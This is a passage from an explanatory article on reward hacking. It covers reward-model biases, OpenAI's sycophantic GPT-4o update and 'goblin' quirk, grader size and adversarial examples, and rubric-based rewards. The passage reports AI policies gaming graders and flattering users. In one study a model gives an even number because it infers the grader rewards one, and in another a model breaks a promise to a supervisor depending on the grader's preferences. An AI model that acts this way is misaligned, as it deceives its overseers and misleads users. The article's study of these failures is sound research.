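Fein and colleagues removed much of this effect without retraining the reward models. They found the direction in a reward model's internal activations that separates long answers from short ones, and subtracted it before the model computed its score. When the corrected reward models were used to pick the best of 64 answers to each mathematics problem, accuracy rose only from 62.1% to 62.8%. The bias therefore seems to do little harm when a grader is used to choose among ordinary answers, but a policy trained against the grader for thousands of steps has far more opportunity to exploit it.

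Correcting one bias can also strengthen another. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that if developers suppress length, training is likely to shift toward flattery and expressed confidence, because these also correlate with high scores. Suppressing length can remove useful content too. In an experiment by Bu and colleagues, which the paper cites, two methods of removing length bias more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer answer.

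Reward models favor confident answers. When Fein and colleagues added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers, the reward models' accuracy at choosing those answers over wrong ones fell by an average of 22.6%. All five models also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it came with a warning that it might be wrong. Training on such scores could teach a policy to stop expressing doubt, which is dangerous in medical advice.

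To measure agreement, the researchers used only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, then had the user suggest a wrong answer. The reward models favored the answer that agreed with the user 24% to 63% of the time. The developers of RewardBench 2 made one that did so 58% of the time, and it scores near the top of that benchmark. Subtracting a direction from the activations didn't work here, because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

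### Where these preferences come from

Biases in human ratings explain only part of the problem. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more like a list, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to leave everything else unchanged. For each feature, they used 100 pairs of answers to compare the choices of four reward models and three language models prompted as judges with the majority choice of three people.

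The graders preferred the altered answer in more than 60% of cases and disagreed with the human majority in about 40%. Choosing at random would produce 50% disagreement, so the graders were not much better than chance on these pairs. For lists, the reward models disagreed with people only about 13% of the time, because people liked lists too. Disagreement was highest for jargon and vagueness, at more than 50%. The judges chose the flattering answer 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people, while the reward models chose it no more often than people did.

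All four reward models had learned from the same preference data, so the researchers could look there for the source of these biases. When only one of two answers in the data used jargon, raters had chosen it only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models strongly favoured jargon. Averaged over all five features, the correlation was +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's choices. Apparently, a reward model can credit an easily detected feature for qualities that are harder to measure. The same may be true of the exclamation marks and bold text that *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists among the features that can sway reward models.

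Telling the grader not to reward a feature may not be enough. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), researchers had Google's Gemma model compare answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which explicitly discourage flattery. They then fitted a reward model to Gemma's choices, with a visible weight for each feature of an answer. Flattery had a positive weight, meaning it raised an answer's score.

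### Two quirks in released models

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) identifies only one new reward signal, which was based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal and other changes, including ones involving memory and fresher data, had each looked beneficial alone but had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". It added that user ratings can favour agreeable answers. The case shows that users' preference for agreement reached a released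 model through the reward. However, OpenAI didn't describe the primary signal or explain how it turned the ratings into rewards, so it is unclear whether a language model graded the answers wrongly.

The tests before release missed the problem partly because they had a similar bias. OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but such trials rely partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. None of the tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and later wrote that this had been the wrong decision.

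The second quirk was harmless, and OpenAI traced it more precisely. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the increase to a reward signal designed to encourage a "Nerdy" personality that users could choose. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, this signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's answers but two thirds of the uses of "goblin", a rate per answer nearly 80 times as high as elsewhere. OpenAI doesn't state that a language model produced the score, but one probably did, because a simple program could hardly measure nerdiness.

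The habit also spread beyond the prompts where it earned a reward. During training, mentions of these creatures rose by almost the same proportion in answers without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI then used some of the model's answers as fine-tuning examples, which made the words even more common. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more than its predecessor did, because its training had started before anyone found the cause. The company has since removed the reward signal and filtered the creatures out of its training data. OpenAI took months to find the source even though mentions of goblins are easy to count. A slight increase in vagueness or unwarranted confidence would be much harder to notice.

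### Answers fitted to what the grader is thought to want

The policies described so far seem to have found their exploits by trial and error. A more capable policy may also use information it finds about its grader. In one test by OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, a user asked a model for a random odd number, but apparently stray data in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number and answered 4.

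In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in successive versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that rewarded a certain style of code, and users or OpenAI leaders who preferred the opposite style. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference between the two copies' code showed how much the model followed the grader over the other authority.

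This difference grew during reinforcement learning, while the differences between authorities other than the grader stayed near zero. In a similar experiment, the model had promised a supervisor not to use a certain tool but couldn't finish its task without it. Whether a late version of the model kept the promise depended heavily on whether the documents had described a grader that rewarded honesty or one that rewarded finishing the task. For an early version, it made little difference.

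The experiments measured how much the model's behavior depended on information about a grader, not how often it exploited a real one. But a policy that can infer what its grader rewards may be able to exploit it without first producing a successful exploit by chance. Exposure, the measure of how often the starting policy writes each pattern, could then underestimate the risk.

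## Whether a grader's size is what makes it exploitable

Even tiny models have been fooled by adversarial examples, which researchers have studied since 2013, at first in image classifiers. Karpathy, however, stressed that judges have billions of parameters when he said they can be gamed. Size is a plausible cause, since nobody can check how a function with that many parameters behaves on every possible text. If it is the cause, a small grader should be harder to exploit than a large one built the same way.

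### Why neural networks have adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues found that they could change a network's label for an image by altering the pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Other networks often mislabeled the same altered images, including networks with a different number of layers or different training examples. The errors therefore couldn't be due only to one network's particular parameters.

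Early explanations blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks, along with overfitting. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that even a purely linear model has adversarial examples if it has enough inputs. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose an attacker shifts every input by a small amount ε, up or down depending on the sign of its weight, so that all the shifts push the score the same way. The score then changes by

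ε · m · d

where m is the average size of a weight and d is the number of inputs. An image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 inputs. If the weights average 0.05 and each pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, shifts by 0.1, the score changes by 0.1 × 0.05 × 784, or 3.92. That is enough to take a classifier from 88% confidence in the right answer to 13%. Shifts of the same size in random directions would mostly cancel out and typically change the score by only about 0.14.

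Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s. The model had 785 parameters, one weight per pixel plus a constant. It misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% when each pixel could be shifted by up to 0.25 to fool it.

The d in the formula is the number of inputs, not the number of parameters. The two are almost equal in a linear model, but a deep network can have any number of parameters for a given number of inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a deep network with enough units, unlike a linear model, can represent a function that resists small changes to its input. However, ordinary training doesn't favor such a function.

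Later work has challenged the linear explanation. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that image classifiers behave much less linearly in the adversarial direction than in a random one, which contradicts the argument's main assumption. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) describes another explanation, that networks rely on features that predict the right answer but are easy to alter. This seems much like the way a reward model gives higher scores for jargon or length. Neither explanation gives the number of parameters as the cause.

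Karpathy's "dhdhdhdh" is closer to what Goodfellow and his co-authors call a rubbish example, an input that belongs to no category, than to a slightly altered proof. They gave digit classifiers images of random noise and counted an error whenever a model gave any digit a probability above 50%. A deep network made this error on 98% of the images, and even a shallow linear model made it on 60%. A third kind of network, which responds only to inputs close to ones it has learned, never made it, but such networks are poor at recognising anything new. These results fit Karpathy's explanation that the judge was extrapolating.

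### Why a policy may not find them

An attacker with access to an image classifier's weights can calculate which way to shift each pixel. A policy in training has no such access to its grader and receives only a score. It also writes whole tokens, which can't be adjusted slightly as pixels can. Training does follow a gradient, but it is taken with respect to the policy's own parameters and estimated from answers the policy already writes.

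A grader can therefore have countless adversarial examples that training never finds. For example, a chat model would almost never write the text found by the directed search described earlier. So even if larger graders had more adversarial examples, training wouldn't necessarily find one sooner.

### A theorem that favours more parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a result that points the opposite way from Karpathy's remark. They measure a model's smoothness by its Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of change in the input. A model with a small L can't be fooled by tiny alterations. Suppose a model with p parameters learns from n examples, each with d inputs, and the labels contain some noise that no input can predict. If the model fits the examples more closely than the noise should allow, then,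 leaving out logarithmic factors,

L ≥ roughly (g / σ) · √(nd / p)

where σ² is the noise level and g is how far the training error falls below it. For 60,000 images of 784 pixels, nd is about 47 million. With g/σ set to 1 for simplicity, a model with 60,000 parameters, one per example, has an L of at least about 28. Only a model with around 47 million parameters could bring L down to 1. Fitting the data smoothly therefore takes d times as many parameters as just fitting it.

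The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take nearly the same value almost everywhere. A fixed smooth function therefore matches n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²), so a family needs at least about e^(nd/L²) functions for one of them to match. A model with p parameters can represent only about e^p meaningfully different functions, so p must be at least about nd/L².

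In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke roughly estimated that a robust model for ImageNet, a standard collection of 14 million photographs, would need 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that people had trained for robustness on ImageNet by then had 0.1 to 1 billion. If anything similar holds for graders, they may need billions of parameters to be robust.

The theorem rules out small models that fit noisy data smoothly, but it doesn't show that large models will be smooth, and a large model can be just as rough as a small one. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) stresses that the law predicts only the "potential" existence of a smooth fit, and argues that without isoperimetry, a number of parameters proportional to the number of training examples may be enough. It is unclear whether text satisfies isoperimetry. Other assumptions have been easier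 to relax. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) covers models with several outputs and examples that depend on one another, and *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites an extension to the losses commonly used for classification.

The theorem may not apply to many reward models. It concerns models that fit their training data below the noise level, and Bubeck and Sellke note that stopping training early could avoid its conclusion. Preference labels are very noisy, and developers usually train on them only once, so a reward model may never fit them that closely. Smoothness also protects only against small changes to the text. A perfectly smooth grader could still give full marks to a region of strange text, and a policy could learn to produce it. The theorem is a good reason to doubt that extra parameters cause fragility, but developers can't use it to determine which grader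 is safe.

### Attacks on language models of different sizes

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024), Howe, McKenzie and colleagues attacked classifiers built from language models of 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters. They built the classifiers much as developers build reward models, and two of the six tasks used human preference data. Their strongest attack used the classifier's gradient to choose ten tokens to add to a text it had classified correctly.

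The results varied by task. When judging whether film reviews were positive, the smallest model failed under almost every attack, while a 12-billion-parameter model failed under fewer than 20%. When detecting spam, the attack worked better on a 6.7-billion-parameter model than on a 124-million-parameter model from the same family. On the preference data, larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust at judging harmlessness, but not clearly so at judging helpfulness. Howe and colleagues conclude that size alone doesn't reliably make a model more robust, though their results don't suggest that it generally makes a model less robust either.

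Size helped more once the researchers trained the classifiers on successful attacks. Larger models reached the same robustness in fewer rounds of this training, but used more computation. They were also more robust when the added tokens appeared near the end of the text instead of at the very end, but no model was very robust when the tokens came at the beginning. At every size, an attacker who doubled their computation gained more than a defender who did the same. This advantage shrank as the models grew, and Howe and colleagues think it might eventually reverse.

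A policy can't use the grader's gradient, so attacks that don't need gradients are more relevant. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) tested whether attacks could make chat models break their safety rules. A gradient-based attack succeeded 99% of the time against a model with 0.5 billion parameters, but 73% of the time against one with 7 billion. Two methods without gradients still succeeded 94% and 97% of the time against the larger model, compared with 99% against the smaller.

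### Graders compared by size

Training a policy against graders of different sizes is a more direct test. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters with GRPO on school mathematics. The judges saw the problem and the policy's solution, but no reference answer, and the reward came from the probabilities they gave to "Yes" and "No". Wang set each judge's pass mark so that it accepted 80% of correct solutions at the start, then tracked how many wrong ones it accepted. These are the results for the smaller policy with three judges from the Qwen2.5 family:

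- The 1.5-billion-parameter judge accepted 45% of wrong solutions at the start and 99% in steps 101 to 150.
- The 3-billion-parameter judge went from 27% to 86%.
- The 7-billion-parameter judge went from 16% to 47%.

Hacking also took longer to start with larger judges. Wang counted it as starting when the false-positive rate had risen 30% of the way from its initial value to 100%. This took 14 steps with the smallest judge, 17 with the middle one and 49 with the largest. Larger judges from the Llama and OLMo families also did better than smaller ones. Karpathy's estimate of 10 or 20 steps therefore fits the two smaller judges better than the largest, although each step used only 64 answers.

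None of the judges clearly made the policies better at mathematics. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 9% by step 150 with the smallest judge, but stayed at 33% with the largest. Correct rewards raised the larger policy's accuracy by about five points but didn't clearly help the smaller one.

These judges have at most 8 billion parameters. The best evidence for Karpathy's claim comes from Zhao and colleagues, who found a different pattern over a wider range. They tested seven Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, on their ten worthless strings, this time with a reference answer. The smallest model accepted the fewest strings, but it was useless as a grader because its verdicts hardly agreed with people's. Acceptance rose sharply at 1.5 and 3 billion, fell at 7 and 14 billion, and rose again at 32 and 72 billion. On average, the 7-billion model accepted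 12.6% of the strings and the 72-billion model accepted 66.8%.

*HARVE* (2026) tested eight scalar reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and one designed to exploit the reward. On average, they preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of cases. The largest model did worse than several smaller ones, including one with 3 billion parameters, on most kinds of exploit.

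| Study | Graders compared | What happened as size increased |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Reward models, 3 million to 3 billion | Quality peaked later and higher |
| Wang | Judges in three families, 1 to 8 billion | Within each family, the larger judge was harder to exploit |
| Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, 0.5 to 72 billion | Acceptance of worthless strings rose, fell and rose again |
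| *HARVE* | Reward models, 0.6 to 20 billion | No consistent change |
| Lyu and colleagues | Seven graders, 0.5 to 35 billion | No clear trend; the smallest was almost never fooled |

### What explains the differences better

Wang's results and those of Zhao and colleagues conflict less than they seem to, because the graders had to catch different things. Wang's policies learned to write fluent solutions that contained a mistake. The 7-billion-parameter judge accepted one in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31. A judge has to check that sum to reject the solution, and larger models are generally better at arithmetic. A response that consists only of "Thought process:" has no sum to check, so rejecting it takes little mathematical skill.

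Whether a model rejects worthless strings seems to depend more on its prompt and training than on its size. With the question in the prompt, the 72-billion-parameter model accepted such strings on GSM8K about seven times as often as the 7-billion-parameter model. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question, the larger model accepted none and the smaller accepted 0.7%. On harder, high-school problems, the larger accepted 2.8% and the smaller 6.1%. Since changing the prompt reversed the gap between the models, the larger model's weakness isn't a direct result of its size.

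The distinction may also help explain why two studies disagree about whether accurate graders are harder to exploit. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, a grader's accuracy on ordinary answers predicted exploitation worse than chance. Wang measured how often each judge scored a right solution above a wrong one before training, and judges that did so more often tended to be fooled less after training (a rank correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of policy and judge). Accuracy on ordinary answers should matter when the policy exploits ordinary-looking mistakes, but much less when it finds a string that is absent from the accuracy test. However, 12 pairings is a small sample, and one judge was fooled much more than another that had scored about the same.

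Training data explains a grader's exploitability better than size does, because graders of the same size differ widely depending on what they were trained on. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model using the first sentences of solutions as examples to reject, and its acceptance of worthless strings fell from 12.6% to 0.1%. A 32-billion-parameter model with the same fine-tuning accepted only 0.8%, although the ordinary model of that size did badly. Fine-tuning can also make a grader easier to fool. Lyu and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model accepted a lone brace on 13% of problems, while a fine-tuned version of it did so on 63%.

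The model family also matters, perhaps for the same reason. Wang's smaller policy was tested against three judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters each. Late in training, it got 47% of its wrong solutions past the Qwen2.5 judge, 76% past the Llama judge and 89% past the OLMo judge. The Qwen2.5 judge with 3 billion parameters did slightly better than the OLMo judge with 7 billion.

Whether a grader reasons before scoring can also matter more than its size. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first produced policies that scored highly under the gold standard, while a 14-billion-parameter judge that didn't reason led to severe reward hacking. Output format alone matters less, since graders that give an immediate verdict range from very hard to very easy to fool.

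The remaining possible cause is the difference between the text a grader was trained on and the text the policy writes. According to *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026), reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on text unlike that data, so good results on familiar text guarantee little about unfamiliar text. This difference probably explains why graders make errors that a policy can find, while training data and reasoning affect how serious those errors are. Size may help indirectly, by giving a grader a better grasp of its task. Gao and colleagues suspected that two reward models with the same loss on held-out comparisons would be equally robust, whether they reached that loss with more parameters or more data, but found only weak evidence for this.

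### Whether larger policies exploit more

Karpathy's remark was about the grader, but the policy's size could matter too. A more capable policy might find the grader's errors sooner, especially if it is more capable than the grader. Gao and colleagues saw little sign of this in the two policies they compared. The policies' gold scores peaked at about the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same for both.

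Wang's results on policy size were inconsistent. Against the 3-billion-parameter judge, hacking began at step 17 with the smaller policy and step 23 with the larger. Against the 7-billion-parameter judge, there was no clear difference. Wang also tested whether the difference in ability between judge and policy determines how soon hacking begins. If it does, a 3-billion-parameter judge should resist a 0.5-billion policy at least as long as a 7-billion judge resists a 1.5-billion one, because its advantage is bigger. Instead, the policy fooled it 2.6 times sooner. Nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy, so the experiments hardly tested the case people worry about most, in which the policy is larger than the judge.

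*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) found a threshold in policy size on a coding task with an exploitable evaluator. The measured level of hacking was 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.65 at 14 billion, while smaller policies showed no visible hacking. A policy may need some skill to carry out an exploit that takes planning, but any policy can carry out a simple one such as writing a single brace.

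Training can matter more than size here too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites a test in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited its tasks 0.6% of the time, while R1-Zero, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, did so 13.9% of the time. The survey draws no general conclusion about scale from such comparisons. A policy can also fool a model larger than itself. Liu and colleagues trained a policy with 8 billion parameters that learned to write answers that deceived gpt-oss-120b.

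### What is left of the claim

The evidence doesn't support the idea that billions of parameters make a grader exploitable. Even a model with 785 parameters has adversarial examples. In most of the direct comparisons above, the larger grader did better or size made no consistent difference. The main exception is that graders with 32 and 72 billion parameters accepted worthless strings more often than smaller ones, but this occurred in one model family and depended largely on the prompt.

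Still, no one has found a size at which graders stop having errors that a search can find. Bukharin and colleagues fooled a reward model that had 340 billion parameters. Developers can read a short rule for comparing two numbers and work out what it will accept, but they can't do this for a neural network that grades open-ended text, whether it has half a billion parameters or several hundred billion. Karpathy's phrase makes sense as a contrast between such networks and simple rules, but it would be misleading as advice on which network to use. A developer who switched from Wang's 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge to the 1.5-billion one would have seen hacking begin at about step 14 instead of step 49.

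## Scoring against a rubric

With a grader of any size, developers can replace the question "how good is this answer?" with a rubric, which is a list of narrower questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, trace the idea to school assessment and describe how finely a rubric can divide a judgment. The range runs from a single overall mark to a set of criteria that are each either true or false of the answer, such as "tells the user to call an ambulance". Most of the training experiments below use true-or-false criteria.

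A narrow criterion, such as whether an answer mentions an ambulance, gives the grader less room to be swayed by a general impression. A confident tone may raise an overall mark, but it doesn't change whether the answer mentions an ambulance. With a score for each criterion, developers can also see which ones a bad answer got credit for.

Rubrics also help GRPO, which gets no training signal from a group of answers with equal scores. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, trained a small policy to rewrite search queries. The share of groups containing any difference in reward rose from 6.5% with a reward of 0 or 1 to 44% with a graded reward that combined a rubric with finer measures of the search results.

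### The weighted sum

A language model checks each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard version as

reward = Σ wᵢ sᵢ / (sum of the positive weights)

where sᵢ is 1 if criterion i is true of the answer and 0 if it isn't, and wᵢ is the criterion's weight. A negative weight marks something the answer should avoid. If the total is below 0, the reward is 0.

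Suppose a user writes that their chest feels tight and their left arm aches. Here is how an invented rubric with four criteria would score three answers:

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Explains that this may be a heart attack | +6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lists other warning signs, such as breathlessness | +4 | No | Yes | Yes |
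| Suggests that the user drive to hospital | −8 | No | No | Yes |
| **Reward** | | **16/20 = 0.80** | **10/20 = 0.50** | **12/20 = 0.60** |

Answer B gets half marks even though it doesn't tell the user to seek help, because points from less important criteria make up for the one it fails. If the other answers in its group score lower, training reinforces Answer B.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a slightly different formula. An answer earns the weight of a negative criterion by avoiding the fault, and the total is divided by the sum of all the weights, ignoring their signs. Answers A, B and C get 0.86, 0.64 and 0.71, and a blank page gets 0.29 because it gives no bad advice. The change makes no difference to GRPO unless a score falls below 0 in the first formula, because the second formula shifts and rescales every score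 in a group in the same way, and GRPO's normalisation cancels that out.

### Early gains

In July 2025, the data company Scale AI published *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), one of the first large tests of rubric rewards. OpenAI models wrote the rubrics for about 20,000 medical and 20,000 science prompts. Each rubric had 7 to 20 criteria, which the models drew from a reference answer and labelled essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or a pitfall (0.9). The models worded pitfalls positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so an answer earned the weight by avoiding the mistake.

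"Rubrics as Rewards" trained a 7-billion-parameter policy with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini as the grader. In one version, the grader checked each criterion, and a formula added up the weights of those the answer met. In another, the grader read the whole rubric and gave the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark worked best. Compared with a policy trained on marks given without a rubric, the policy trained this way had relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Using the same general criteria for every prompt worked less well than writing a rubric for each one.

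In a smaller experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested them on 1,000 others.

| What the grader had besides the prompt and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

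Giving the grader only a reference answer produced about two thirds of the largest gain, so much of the benefit seems to come from giving it expert information in any form. In the main HealthBench results, GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the test, so some of the gain may come from answers that GPT-4o-mini scored highly but that were no better. This is less of a concern for the GPQA-Diamond results, because those questions have known answers.

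### A weak verifier and a strong one

Wang and colleagues planted biases in rubric graders to see whether a policy would find them. Mahmoud and colleagues studied the mistakes that graders make without planted biases. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy on 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, with rubrics written by language models. The verifier, which checked the criteria, was either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger and more expensive gpt-oss-120b. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) regraded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts. The panel's grades did not affect training.

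On the untrained policy's answers, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while gpt-oss-120b agreed on 92% in both subjects.

At each check, the researchers took the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the verifier newly credits criteria worth 200 points and the panel unanimously rejects 100 points' worth, the rate is 50%.

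| Subject and verifier | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|
| Medicine, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, gpt-oss-120b | 19% to 28%, with no upward trend |

Two larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, earned higher scores from the panel in medicine, but their exploitation rates under GPT-4o-mini also rose by about 25 percentage points.

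The share of new credits that are mistaken can rise even if the policy isn't getting worse, because real improvements become rarer while the number of mistaken credits stays the same. The HealthBench results are better evidence of a decline. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the medical policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% at step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With gpt-oss-120b, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450.

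Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a larger decline in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter policy with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier and measured quality with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold standard. On the hardest HealthBench prompts, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and averaged 28.2% between steps 400 and 600, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. In both studies, quality improved for much longer than Karpathy's 10 or 20 steps before it fell.

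A fixed test would have given little warning of how differently the two verifiers behave in training. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the verifiers' verdicts with those of medical experts on about 3,200 criteria, using an accuracy measure that weights passes and fails equally. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2. The panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as gpt-oss-120b, so some of the credits that the panel rejected in the gpt-oss-120b runs may have been correct.

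### How verifiers misread a criterion

The researchers used GPT-5.4 to help sort 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by the reason for the mistake. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the answer met only some of them. An answer might give the dose of a medicine but not the daily maximum when the criterion required both. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something as stated when the answer only implied it or left out the required explanation. In the other 29.4%, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the right claim, as when it recommended a different blood test from the one in the criterion.

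GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as gpt-oss-120b, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. The verifiers' instructions already required them to pass a criterion only if the answer met every part of it. The policy can earn credit for a criterion with sensible text that falls just short of meeting it.

### A warning from the policy's own probabilities

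Regrading answers with three frontier models is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needs no grader. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, had it write answers, and then measured how probable the same policy would find those answers without the rubric. The self-internalization gap is the average, per token, of

log π(y | x) − log π(y | x, rubric)

where x is the prompt and y is an answer that the policy wrote with the rubric in view. If a typical token has a probability of 0.5 with the rubric and 0.4 without it, the gap is log 0.4 − log 0.5, or about −0.22. A gap near zero means that the policy already tends to write what it would write if it could see the rubric.

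Answers written with the rubric in view make a good target because they meet far more of the criteria. In medicine, the panel gave the untrained policy 0.75 when the policy could see the rubric and 0.25 when it couldn't. Training with GPT-4o-mini never raised its score without the rubric above 0.38. The policy could already satisfy most of the criteria when it saw them, so training mainly had to teach it to anticipate them.

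In all four main runs, the gap rose and fell with the panel's score (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The verifier's own score was highest at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had begun to fall. In the medical runs with GPT-4o-mini, stopping where the gap peaked lowered panel reward by at most 0.13%, while stopping where the verifier's score peaked lowered it by 0.45% to 1.81%. The gap therefore gave an accurate warning, but acting on it would have improved panel reward only slightly in these runs.

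The gap also can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself, because it measures only how close the policy has come to answers written for that rubric. With gpt-oss-120b as the grader, the gap kept improving until the end of training, although the policy had developed a different problem by then.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A policy can earn a high score without deceiving the verifier if the rubric doesn't cover everything that matters. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the untrained policy's answers. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they judged by the rubric, but preferred the untrained policy on 78.4% when they judged overall quality without the rubric.

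The models also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric:

| Quality | Untrained policy | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, while only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. It's easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could mislead. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest rise was for safety disclaimer criteria, from 25.6% to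 60.4%.

These are correlations. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more inclusion criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed. Factual correctness seems to have declined mainly because the longer answers made more claims.

The overall rating, as measured by GPT-5.4 alone, fell less with a better verifier. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

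Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, found the same problem with another verifier, a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters. When they trained a policy on the same medical prompts, its answers grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters. GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy's answers to the untrained policy's only 3.1% of the time.

Both studies gave the judges the same instructions, under which a long answer with several errors should score below a shorter, fully accurate one. The results depend heavily on this wording. When Ryu and colleagues tested some of their other policies with instructions from another study, the win rate of a policy whose answers averaged 6,748 characters rose from 20.7% to 88.6%. They didn't report this test for the policy with the 3.1% win rate. Rubric training clearly made the answers much longer, but how much worse that made them depends partly on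 how much a reader minds the length.

### Penalties and vetoes

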